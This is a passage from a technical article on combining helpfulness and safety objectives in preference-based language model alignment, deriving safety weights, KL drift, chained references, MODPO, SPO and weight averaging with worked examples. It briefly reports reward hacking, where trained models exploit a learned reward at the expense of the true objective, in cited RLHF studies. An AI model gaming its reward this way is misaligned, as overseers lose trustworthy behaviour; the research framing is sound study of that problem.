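This is the optimum of a single combined step with penalty strength $\beta_1$ and safety weight $\lambda = \beta_1/\beta_2$. So any pair of penalty strengths corresponds to some combined objective, though perhaps not the one the developer intended.

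The three-response example from the last section had $\beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$, so its second step needs a penalty strength of 0.5. The table shows what other strengths would produce when starting from the same reward-aligned model.

| Strength in step two | Safety weight $\lambda$ | A: helpful, harmful | B: helpful, safe | C: refusal | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.598 | 0.302 | 0.101 | −0.62 |
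| 1 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.398 | 0.133 | −0.49 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.238 | 0.571 | 0.190 | −0.25 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.038 | 0.722 | 0.241 | −0.04 |

A developer who leaves the penalty strength at 1 gets response probabilities of 0.469, 0.398 and 0.133 instead of 0.238, 0.571 and 0.190. The first response is the harmful one, so it is about twice as likely as intended. Multiplying the strength by $\lambda$ instead of dividing raises its probability further, to 0.598. Neither run would look like a failure, because each reaches the exact optimum for a smaller safety weight.

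Setting $\lambda = 1$ is not a neutral default either, because the reward and the safety score come from separate sets of comparisons and can have different scales. In the Bradley–Terry model, the scale of each depends on how consistently annotators chose. If annotators agree more often about safety than about helpfulness, safety scores spread more widely, and the same $\lambda$ gives safety more influence.

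The rule also helps in interpreting published settings. Wachi and colleagues use $\beta = 0.1$ when they train for helpfulness first and $\beta = 0.01$ when they train for safety first, and in both cases $\beta/\lambda$ is the penalty strength in the second step. Setting $\beta/\lambda = 0.1$ would therefore mean a tilt by $r/0.1 + g/0.1$ when helpfulness comes first, but by $r/0.1 + g/0.01$ when safety comes first, which puts ten times as much weight on safety.

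Someone who realigns another developer's model may not know $\beta_1$, and then can't calculate $\lambda$. They can still meet a safety threshold by finding the $\beta_2$ at which the average safety score reaches it, because the projection in the last section involves only $\pi_r$ and $g$. Not knowing $\beta_1$ does matter for methods that reconstruct the reward from the model's probabilities. Huang and colleagues give a version of their method for models trained at different strengths, but it requires knowing those strengths because it rescales each model's log-ratio by its own strength.

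### Drift does not add up across steps

Each step has its own KL penalty, so one might expect the final model's drift from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to be the sum of the drifts in the two steps. To see why it isn't, call the final policy $\pi^\star$ and split its log-ratio to the original reference model:

$$\log \frac{\pi^\star(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi^\star(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)} + \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

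The last term is $r(x,y)/\beta - \log Z_r(x)$, by the definition of $\pi_r$. Averaging over the final policy's responses to one prompt gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star \,\|\, \pi_r) + \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}[r]}{\beta} - \log Z_r.$$

In the example, the model drifts by 0.109 in the reward step and by 0.486 in the safety step, yet the final model is only $0.486 + 0.726 - 1.030 = 0.182$ from the original. The reward step made the harmful response more likely, and the safety step first had to undo that increase.

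The drift of the first step is itself $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}[r]/\beta - \log Z_r$. Substituting this gives the exact correction to the sum:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_r \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star \,\|\, \pi_r) + \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}[r]}{\beta}$$

The total is smaller than the sum when the second step lowers the average reward, and larger when it raises it.

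| Second step | Drift in step one | Drift in step two | Sum | Final drift from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, $\lambda = 2$ | 0.109 | 0.486 | 0.595 | 0.182 |
| Safety, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.109 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.028 |
| The same reward again, strength 1 | 0.109 | 0.057 | 0.166 | 0.296 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the model is closer to the original after the safety step than it was after the reward step. In the last row, both steps are small and go in the same direction, and the total divergence is larger than the sum of the two steps' divergences. During the second step, a developer sees only the divergence from $\pi_r$, which neither estimates nor limits the total drift. Measuring the total requires computing the divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ separately.

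### The weight that belongs to a threshold

Everything so far holds for any fixed positive $\lambda$, but a developer who starts from a safety threshold $b$ needs the particular value $\lambda^\star$. The dual function shows what $\lambda^\star$ has to satisfy. For each $\lambda \ge 0$ it records the best value of the Lagrangian:

$$D(\lambda) = \max_\pi L(\pi, \lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\log Z_{r+\lambda g}(x)\big] - \lambda b$$

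If a policy meets the threshold, its Lagrangian is at least as large as its penalized reward, because the extra term $\lambda(\mathbb{E}_\pi[g] - b)$ is not negative. So $D(\lambda)$ is never below the best penalized reward among policies that meet the threshold. Strong duality holds here because some policy strictly exceeds the threshold (Slater's condition), so the minimum of $D$ equals that best reward. The weight $\lambda^\star$ minimizes $D$.

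If the threshold in the example is the average safety score of the $\lambda = 2$ policy, about −0.248, then $D$ is 1.03 at $\lambda = 0$, 0.66 at 1, 0.54 at 2 and 0.81 at 4. The minimum is at $\lambda = 2$, and its value, 0.54, is the penalized reward of that policy.

Slater's condition also limits how large $\lambda^\star$ can be. Write $R(\pi)$ for the penalized reward, and let $\bar\pi$ be a policy whose average safety exceeds $b$ by at least $\xi > 0$. Then

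$$R(\pi^\star) = D(\lambda^\star) \;\ge\; L(\bar\pi, \lambda^\star) \;\ge\; R(\bar\pi) + \lambda^\star \xi, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda^\star \le \frac{R(\pi^\star) - R(\bar\pi)}{\xi}.$$

In the example, the policy that always refuses gives an upper limit of 8.7. This is far above the true value of 2, but it means the search doesn't need to go past 8.7.

The slope of $D$ at $\lambda$ is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{r+\lambda g}}[g] - b$, the amount by which the policy's average safety at that weight exceeds the threshold. Average safety never falls as $\lambda$ rises, so $D$ is convex. This means $\lambda$ is too small if average safety is below the threshold, and too large if average safety is above it and $\lambda$ is positive. The methods below differ mainly in how they measure this gap and in how much training each measurement takes.

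### Sweeping, or solving for the weight first

The simplest method is to run the second step at several values of $\beta/\lambda$, test each model and keep the one with the smallest $\lambda$ that meets the threshold. Wachi and colleagues search this way in their main experiments. Two-step training reduces the compute needed, because every run starts from the same reward-aligned model. But the number of runs grows quickly with the number of safety scores: three scores with five candidate weights each give 125 combinations.

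Huang and colleagues avoid this by finding $\lambda^\star$ before they train the final model. The formula for $D$ contains only an average over the reference model's responses, which a developer can estimate from samples. In one experiment, they drew 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. To estimate the tilted policy's average safety at any trial value of $\lambda$, they weight each response by $e^{(r+\lambda g)/\beta}$, rescale the weights for each prompt to sum to one, and average the safety scores with those weights. They then find $\lambda^\star$ by gradient descent on $D$, without training a language model. With several safety scores, $D$ is still convex and has one variable per score, so they don't need a grid search.

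After this search, they train the language model once. They label pairs of responses with synthetic preferences drawn from a Bradley–Terry model for $r + \lambda^\star g$, then fit the policy with the DPO loss. The estimated safety gains predicted those of the trained models well across eight thresholds. The estimate of $\lambda^\star$ stabilized with about 600 prompts, but it tended to be too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially for strict thresholds. This is probably because a small sample often contains no very safe response, so reaching the same average takes a larger weight.

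The same search fits between the two steps. Since $Z_{r+\lambda g} = Z_r\,Y$, we can rewrite the dual function as an average over the reward-aligned model:

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_r}\big[e^{\lambda g(x,y)/\beta}\big]\Big] - \lambda b + \text{constant}$$

Huang and colleagues derive an equivalent form, in which the implicit reward of a model trained only on safety comparisons replaces $g$. A developer who has $\pi_r$ and a safety score can therefore sample from $\pi_r$, solve for $\lambda$ and set the second penalty to $\beta/\lambda$, without using the reward. This won't necessarily take fewer samples than starting from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In the example, the final policy is farther from $\pi_r$ than from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and reweighting becomes less reliable as the two policies get farther apart.

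### Why some methods iterate

The closed form for $D$ assumes that training can reach the exact tilt, but an actual network can express only some policies. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* that methods which solve for the weight only once are therefore not optimal for such a network.

Suppose we change the example so that the network in the second step cannot distinguish A from B and can only raise or lower their probabilities together, in the proportion they have in $\pi_r$. Reducing the harmful response to 0.238 then requires raising refusals to 0.690, which takes a safety weight of about 4.2. The weight of 2 from the exact theory would leave the harmful response at 0.557. One-step and two-step training still agree at each fixed $\lambda$, because their objectives rank policies in the same order, but meeting the threshold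 now takes a larger weight.

Zhang and colleagues therefore alternate between training the model to maximize the Lagrangian for the current weight $\lambda$ and updating $\lambda$ by taking a descent step on the dual function. They prove that this finds an optimal constrained policy up to a gap that depends on what the network can represent.

This differs from the primal-dual training in Safe RLHF, which updates the policy and $\lambda$ together. There, $\lambda$ is updated based on a policy that has not yet fully adjusted to the last change, and the two can oscillate around the solution instead of converging to it. The average over many rounds may converge even when the last model does not, but that is of little use to a developer who wants to release one model. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes guarantees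 for the last model as an open question in this setting and addresses it with optimistic updates, which use earlier gradients to predict the next one.

Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, combine a changing weight with stepwise training. They run DPO on the reward comparisons once, then repeatedly train on the safety comparisons and adjust $\lambda$. Their safety loss contains the log-ratios of both the reward-aligned model $\pi_r$ and the new policy to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, divided by $\lambda$. The original reference model cancels, leaving exactly the DPO loss with reference $\pi_r$ and strength $\beta/\lambda$. For a fixed $\lambda$, the loss is therefore the same as SACPO's, and the paper adds a rule for updating $\lambda$. After each round, the algorithm samples responses from the current model, collects several safety labels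 for each from annotators, and estimates the average cost from those labels. The guarantee applies to a model picked at random from all the rounds.

Du and colleagues criticize SACPO for requiring $\lambda^\star$ in advance, and say that its error bounds contain an unbounded gap between the true and chosen weights. The limit derived above bounds that gap if the chosen weight also lies below the limit, as Wachi and colleagues assume. But the gap appears in an exponent in SACPO's bounds, and collecting more comparisons would not shrink it. In practice, Du and colleagues also fix $\lambda$ at 1, 2, 3 or 4 in one version of their method, and in the other they replace the annotators with an existing cost model.

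### Averaging two models' weights

Wachi and colleagues prefer not to update $\lambda$ during training, because repeated training takes a lot of computation and measurements of a language model's safety are noisy. Their alternative, P-SACPO, trains one model in the second step with a safety weight $\bar\lambda$ that is deliberately too large. In their experiments $\beta$ is 0.1 and $\beta/\bar\lambda$ is 0.01, so $\bar\lambda = 10$. P-SACPO then averages the parameters of this over-safe model with those of the reward-aligned model from the first step, which corresponds to $\lambda = 0$. The over-safe model gets weight $q$ and the reward-aligned model gets $1-q$. Each new value of $q$ requires testing but no training. Wachi and colleagues justify the averaging by its past success with models trained from the same starting model and do not derive it from their theorem.

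There is an exact counterpart that does follow from the theorem. Instead of averaging parameters, take a weighted geometric mean of the two models' response probabilities and normalize it. Since $\pi_{r+\bar\lambda g}$ is proportional to $\pi_r\, e^{\bar\lambda g/\beta}$,

$$\pi_r(y \mid x)^{1-q}\; \pi_{r+\bar\lambda g}(y \mid x)^{q} \;\propto\; \pi_r(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{q\bar\lambda}{\beta}\, g(x,y)\right).$$

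The mixture is the optimal policy for safety weight $q\bar\lambda$. Choosing $q = \lambda^\star/\bar\lambda$ would give the constrained optimum if $\bar\lambda \ge \lambda^\star$. In the example, an equal geometric mixture of the reward-aligned model and the $\lambda = 4$ model gives probabilities of 0.238, 0.571 and 0.190, which match the policy for $\lambda = 2$. An arithmetic average of the two models' probabilities would leave the harmful response at 0.376.

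Averaging parameters only approximates this mixture. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating and normalizing. If the logits were linear in the parameters, averaging parameters would average logits, and the next-token probabilities would be exact geometric mixtures. In a real network they are not linear. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the two models' parameters and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of a logit. To second order, the averaged model's logit differs from the average of the two logits by

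$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\, q(1-q)\, \delta^\top H\, \delta.$$

This error grows with the square of the distance between the models. A larger $\bar\lambda$ normally moves the second model further away, so it tends to make the approximation worse.

Even with linear logits, the averaged model would not match the exact mixture over whole responses, because the exact mixture normalizes once over all complete responses, while a language model normalizes at every token. At each point in a response, the normalizer for the next-token mixture is 1 if the two models assign the same next-token probabilities and less than 1 if they differ. Dividing by it gives extra probability to responses that pass through points of disagreement, which likely include the points where one model begins to refuse and the other to comply. Computing the exact mixture would avoid this but require a sum over every possible response.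 The developer therefore cannot rely on $q\bar\lambda$ as the safety weight of the averaged model and has to choose $q$ by testing.

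## Why the second step must take the first step's model as its reference

The safety step needs a set of starting weights and a reference model from which the KL penalty measures drift. In ordinary DPO, both come from the same model. Le, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, explain that developers usually start the policy at the reference model to keep optimization stable. In two-step training, a developer might start from the reward-aligned model $\pi_r$ but leave the penalty tied to the original $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This is an easy mistake to make because the most common reference is the instruction-tuned model, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The mistake changes the optimum, which depends on the reference and not on the starting weights.

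### The starting weights do not appear in the objective

A safety step that starts from $\pi_r$ but penalizes drift from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ maximizes

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[g] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

If the second step uses $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as its reference, its optimum is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ tilted by $\lambda g$, which does not depend on the reward $r$. In the three-response example, the harmful answer A, the safe and helpful answer B and the refusal C end with probabilities 0.111, 0.533 and 0.356, the same as if the reward step had been skipped.

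We can follow the loss of the reward in detail for natural gradient ascent, an idealized optimizer that measures the size of an update by how much it changes the policy's probabilities. If the network can represent any policy and the steps are very small, each log-probability changes at the rate $\lambda g - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, minus a term that is the same for all responses. The influence of the starting point then decays exponentially. Let $s = e^{-\beta t}$, where $t$ is training time, so that $s$ falls from 1 towards 0. Starting from $\pi_r$, the policy at each moment is

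$$\pi_t \propto \pi_{\text{ref}} \exp\!\left(\frac{s\,r + (1-s)\,\lambda g}{\beta}\right) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \pi_t \propto \pi_{\text{ref}} \exp\!\left(\frac{r + (1-s)\,\lambda g}{\beta}\right).$$

The left formula applies when the penalty uses $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as its reference, and the right one applies when it uses $\pi_r$. The table gives the probabilities of A, B and C along both paths, with $\beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$ as before.

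| $s$ | Penalty towards $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Penalty towards $\pi_r$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 0.714, 0.214, 0.071 | 0.714, 0.214, 0.071 |
| 0.5 | 0.362, 0.434, 0.205 | 0.469, 0.398, 0.133 |
| 0.25 | 0.211, 0.506, 0.284 | 0.345, 0.492, 0.164 |
| 0 (optimum) | 0.111, 0.533, 0.356 | 0.238, 0.571, 0.190 |

In the middle column, the ratio of B to C falls from 3 to 1.5, its value before the reward step. The model keeps some helpfulness only if the developer stops training early, which also weakens the safety tilt. In the right-hand column, the ratio stays at 3 throughout, so stopping early weakens only the safety tilt.

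A safety test would not reveal that the second step used the wrong reference, because the harmful answer ends with a probability of 0.111, lower than the 0.238 it has with the right reference. But the wrong reference also makes refusals nearly twice as common and lowers the average reward from 0.73 to 0.52.

The same thing happens with DPO. When a safety run with strength $\beta/\lambda$ starts from $\pi_r$ but uses $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as its reference, the implicit reward is already $r/\lambda$, up to a constant per prompt. DPO fits the implicit reward to the safety comparisons, so it corrects everything the model learned about helpfulness as if it were an error about safety. For example, annotators comparing B and C for safety choose each half of the time, but the implicit reward initially favours B by about 0.35, so training removes this lead. With $\pi_r$ as the reference, the implicit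 reward starts at zero for every response, and the gradient from comparisons between equally safe answers averages to zero.

A run that starts from the supervised fine-tuned model but uses the first step's model, $\pi_r$, as its reference has the same optimum as SACPO. Wachi and colleagues' pseudocode for the safety step accordingly specifies a reference model and a penalty strength but no starting weights.

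### Keeping the original reference and adding a margin

A developer can keep $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the loss without losing the reward, by adding the reward to the loss as well. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, do this in a method called multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO). The derivation starts from the combined optimum $\pi_{r+\lambda g}$ and solves its formula for the safety score:

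$$g(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{\lambda} \log \frac{\pi_{r+\lambda g}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\lambda}\, r(x,y) + \frac{\beta}{\lambda} \log Z_{r+\lambda g}(x)$$

For a pair in which annotators judged $y_w$ safer than $y_l$, write $\Delta f$ for $f(x,y_w) - f(x,y_l)$. The last term cancels in the difference, and putting a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of the optimum gives the loss

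$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\, \Delta \log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - \frac{1}{\lambda}\, \Delta r\right)\right].$$

This is the DPO loss for the safety data with one extra term, $\Delta r/\lambda$, which Zhou and colleagues call the margin. In the example, B is safer than A but has a lower reward. Safety alone would require raising B's probability relative to A's by a factor of 8. The reward difference halves that factor, so the loss is lowest when the policy raises the relative probability by a factor of 4, as the combined optimum does.

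The margin requires a reward for each response in the safety data. If the developer has already run DPO on the helpfulness data, the resulting model $\hat\pi_r$ supplies one, its implicit reward $\beta \log(\hat\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Inserting this into the MODPO loss gives

$$\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\, \Delta \log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - \frac{1}{\lambda}\, \Delta\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\hat\pi_r}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right) = \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\, \Delta \log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\hat\pi_r}.$$

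The original reference cancels, as it does in Du and colleagues' safety loss. The right-hand side is the quantity inside the ordinary DPO loss with reference $\hat\pi_r$ and strength $\beta/\lambda$. So MODPO with an implicit margin and DPO with a chained reference have the same loss, and therefore the same gradients, for every pair of responses and every policy $\pi_\theta$.

This identity holds under weaker assumptions than Theorem 1, which compares optima and requires the exact $\pi_r$. The two losses agree even if $\hat\pi_r$ is a poor model, the dataset is small, or annotators do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that minimizing either loss reaches the combined optimum.

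In their safety experiment, Zhou and colleagues reverse the order and use weights that sum to one. They first train a harmless model $\pi_h$ with DPO, then train on helpfulness comparisons for the combined reward $(1-w)\,r_{\text{harmless}} + w\,r_{\text{helpful}}$. The same cancellation leaves a DPO loss with strength $\beta/w$ and a reference proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{w}\; \pi_h(y \mid x)^{1-w}.$$

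The second step's reference is a geometric mixture of the original model and the harmless model $\pi_h$, because $\pi_h$ was trained on the harmlessness reward at full weight, while the combined reward gives that reward a weight of only $1-w$. Training the harmless model at strength $\beta/(1-w)$ instead of $\beta$ would have made that model itself the reference.

### When the margin comes from a reward model

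The margin can also come from a separately trained reward model $\hat r$. The loss is then the same as the DPO loss with a reference proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\hat r/\beta}$, the exact tilt of the original model by $\hat r$. There is no need to train this reference or compute its normalizer, because the normalizer cancels within each pair. An explicit margin avoids the errors that a DPO run makes in approximating the tilt, but not the errors in $\hat r$.

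Zhou and colleagues also describe a version for rewards that come without comparisons. They label pairs of responses at random and train on these labels with the reward as the margin. Because random labels favour neither response, the optimum is the implied reference, which is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ tilted by the reward.

MODPO's loss trains on one set of comparisons and takes a score for the other criterion. A model can supply that score, so the two datasets need not share prompts or annotators. With an implicit margin, MODPO doesn't need a separate reward model either. Wachi and colleagues therefore overstate their criticism that MODPO needs separate reward and safety models and responses judged on both criteria. SACPO is still more flexible in the second step, where it can use a method other than DPO.

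An explicit margin is useful when the first score did not come from comparisons. In a question-answering experiment, Zhou and colleagues took public reward models for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness, used one as the margin and trained directly on human preferences, with no first round of language model training. The chained form is more convenient for realigning a finished model, because it doesn't require the model its makers started from, which they may not have released. Computing the implicit margin separately would require it.

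In their safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues compared three designs that varied the form of the margin and which dataset came first, and found none consistently better. They started every safety run from the same supervised fine-tuned model, so their implicit-margin runs differ from SACPO in both the starting point and the weights.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a simpler method that keeps $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and trains on both datasets at once, using a weighted sum of their DPO losses. This does not target the combined reward. If both datasets rank the same pair and the weights are equal, the summed loss fits the average of the two preference probabilities, whereas the combined reward adds the scores before converting them to a probability. For A and B in the example, annotators prefer B in 33% of helpfulness comparisons and 74% of safety comparisons. The average is 54%, but adding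 the two scores gives 59%. In tests with simulated feedback, MODPO consistently outperformed the summed loss. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to learning one objective at a time.

### Counting the first reward twice

Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, use the chained reference and also keep the first reward in the objective. Their method, SPO, maximizes

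$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[g] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$$

in the second round, with $\lambda = 1$ in their version and a non-negative weight $\alpha$ on the earlier reward. The optimum is $\pi_r$ tilted by $\alpha r + \lambda g$. Since $\pi_r$ is itself $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ tilted by $r$,

$$\pi_{\text{SPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{(1+\alpha)\, r(x,y) + \lambda\, g(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

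The reward therefore enters the exact optimum twice, with a total weight of $1+\alpha$. A single combined step would give the same policy if it used safety weight $\lambda/(1+\alpha)$ and penalty strength $\beta/(1+\alpha)$.

The imbalance grows with the number of rounds. If every round adds all earlier rewards with weight $\alpha$, then after $n$ rounds the reward from round $i$ has weight $1 + (n-i)\alpha$. Four rounds with $\alpha = 0.1$ give weights of 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1. Changing the order of the datasets therefore changes the target, which doesn't happen in a plain chain with matching penalties.

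Lou and colleagues add the term to keep the average of each earlier reward above a threshold. They support it with a gradient analysis showing that, compared with plain sequential DPO ($\alpha = 0$), the term gives more weight to pairs in which the response preferred on the new criterion also has the higher earlier reward, and less weight to pairs in which the criteria conflict. They describe plain sequential DPO as ignoring the earlier alignment, and it lost more helpfulness in their experiments.

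Theorem 1 contradicts that description. When $\alpha = 0$, the exact optimum still includes $r$ at full weight, because the penalty is measured relative to $\pi_r$. Lou and colleagues are right, however, that the plain chain doesn't guarantee an average reward above a chosen level, and in the example the safety step lowers it. A developer who needs that guarantee has a second constraint. Its Lagrange multiplier is $\alpha$, which should be zero if the policy meets the threshold without it. In the example, setting $\alpha = 1$ would raise the average reward from 0.73 to 0.92, but it would also raise the probability of the harmful answer from 0.238 to 0.417.

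The extra term also lets a developer correct a reward step that was too weak. Once $\pi_r$ is fixed, changing the second penalty strength alters only the weight on $g$, but raising $\alpha$ increases the weight on $r$ without repeating the first step. Using the extra term in the SPO loss is the same as running DPO with an extrapolated reference proportional to $\pi_r^{1+\alpha}/\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha}$, which is further from the original model than $\pi_r$.

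### No reference, or several

Some preference losses have no reference model. *SimPO* (2024), short for simple preference optimization, drops it and so avoids running a second model during training. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives the loss in full. The implicit reward is

$$\frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, and the preferred response has to lead by a target margin $\gamma$.

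Without the division by length and with $\gamma = 0$, fitting this loss to safety comparisons with strength $\beta/\lambda$ gives an optimum proportional to $e^{\lambda g/\beta}$. This is a tilt of the uniform distribution, which gives every possible response the same probability. The optimum therefore depends on neither the reward nor anything $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ learned about which responses make sense. In the example, B and C become equally likely.

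Real training would stop long before it reached such a policy, because it starts from a capable model, takes a limited number of steps and sees only a tiny fraction of possible responses. But any helpfulness that survives a reference-free safety step comes from the starting weights, as it also does when the penalty refers to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Dropping the reference in the reward step is less of a problem, because the resulting model can still serve as the reference for a safety step with DPO, which tilts it by $g$. Among policies with the same average safety, the final policy is then the closest to that model, even though it is not the optimum for $r + \lambda g$ relative to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

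A developer might instead penalize drift from both models, in the hope of keeping the reward gains while staying close to the original. Suppose the safety step gives a share $a$ of the penalty to $\pi_r$ and the rest to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[g] - \beta\,\Big[a\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r) + (1-a)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that a weighted sum of KL penalties towards several references has the same optimum as a single penalty towards their normalized geometric mean, with the same weights. If the references are $\pi_r$ with weight $a$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with weight $1-a$, that mean is proportional to $\pi_r^{a}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-a}$, or equivalently to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{a r/\beta}$. The first reward therefore keeps only the fraction $a$ of its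 weight. Zhou and colleagues' safety experiment used a reference of this kind but didn't describe it that way.

The table compares these choices for the safety step, again with $\beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$.

| Safety step | Reference, up to normalization | Weight on $r$ | A: harmful | B: helpful, safe | C: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reference | uniform | 0 | 0.059 | 0.471 | 0.471 |
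| Original reference | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | 0 | 0.111 | 0.533 | 0.356 |
| Both, equal shares | $\pi_r^{0.5}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{0.5}$ | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.566 | 0.267 |
| Chained reference | $\pi_r$ | 1 | 0.238 | 0.571 | 0.190 |
| SPO, $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\pi_r^{1.1}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-0.1}$ | 1.1 | 0.254 | 0.569 | 0.177 |
| SPO, $\alpha = 1$ | $\pi_r^{2}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-1}$ | 2 | 0.417 | 0.500 | 0.083 |

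Le and colleagues had earlier handled several references by maximizing a lower bound on the objective. Their solution uses a weighted harmonic mean of the probabilities that the references assign to a response, which favors the smaller ones. For $\pi_r$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, this mean is not $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ tilted by any fixed multiple of $r$, so no combined objective matches it exactly.

They combined unrelated open models, not successive stages of one model, and found a problem that also matters for two-step training. The policy starts as a copy of one of the references, and the others can give very different probabilities to the same responses, which can make training unstable or even make the loss diverge. They therefore clip the other references' log-probabilities to a range around those of the starting model. A chained reference avoids this mismatch at the start, because the developer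 can use $\pi_r$ as both the starting point and the reference.

### Chained references in published recipes

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference for the penalty in the first iteration of reinforcement learning, and the previously fine-tuned checkpoint in each later iteration. Because the references are chained this way, the rewards of all iterations add up in the exact theory.

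The recipe also adds a language modelling loss on the supervised fine-tuning data to each run to counteract forgetting, and the theorem does not cover this term. The loss pulls the policy towards the same data in every iteration, so the optimum is no longer an exact tilt of the last checkpoint, and the tilts from successive steps no longer multiply exactly.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a study of prolonged training on reasoning tasks, also replaced the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy, but it did so because the KL term came to dominate the loss and the updates shrank. It repeated this periodically, restarting the optimizer each time. If each round were optimized exactly, $k$ rounds on the same reward would only weaken the KL penalty towards the original model from $\beta$ to $\beta/k$.

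Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested whether weakening the penalty works as well as resetting the reference. They trained small models to summarize Reddit posts. A separate "gold" reward model labelled the training comparisons, which let them measure the true reward as well as the learned one. After about five rounds, runs with $\beta = 0.3$ and regular reference resets should match runs with $\beta = 0.06$ and a fixed reference. The learned rewards were similar at that point, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets.

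Ackermann and colleagues then kept the original reference and lowered its penalty to $\beta/i$ in round $i$. If every round reached its exact optimum, this schedule would produce the same policy as resetting the reference to the latest model each round. It did better than a constant penalty but worse than resetting. They attribute the advantage of resetting to the penalty towards the latest model, which keeps the policy near responses that the reward model still scores accurately. The choice of reference can therefore matter even when two methods have the same exact optimum.

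The benefit of resets varied by model and dataset. For a one-billion-parameter model, resets raised the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to the reference summaries from 62% to 78%, but for the largest Qwen model they made almost no difference. On a second dataset of general instructions, the largest model had a higher win rate with a fixed reference than with resets (53% against 49%). Resetting the reference in DPO changed the summarization results by less than two percentage points in either direction. The gains from resets in reinforcement learning are therefore weak evidence that chaining helps DPO in any way other than giving it the right optimum.

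Other recipes have no KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues list the reports on the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models as examples. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes several stages of reinforcement learning without a penalty. Every stage trains instruction following, human preferences and tool use together, and later stages add safety. When the developers trained one capability alone, the model often learned to exploit that capability's reward and got worse at behaviours the stage didn't train. Without a penalty, no reference model carries earlier rewards forward, so they are part of a stage's objective only if that stage's own reward includes them.

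## The conditions for an exact equality

A chain can fail even with a penalty. Researchers have trained language models with penalties other than the KL divergence, and Wachi and colleagues say their theorem fails for these. The KL penalty is one of several premises behind the equality. Each can fail separately, and some matter less than the published proof suggests.

### Penalties other than KL

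The usual alternatives come from a family called f-divergences. Each is built from a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$:

$$D_f(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

The choice $f(t) = t \log t$ gives the KL penalty used so far, and $f(t) = \tfrac12 (t-1)^2$ gives half the chi-squared divergence. With the chi-squared penalty, the optimum of the reward step is

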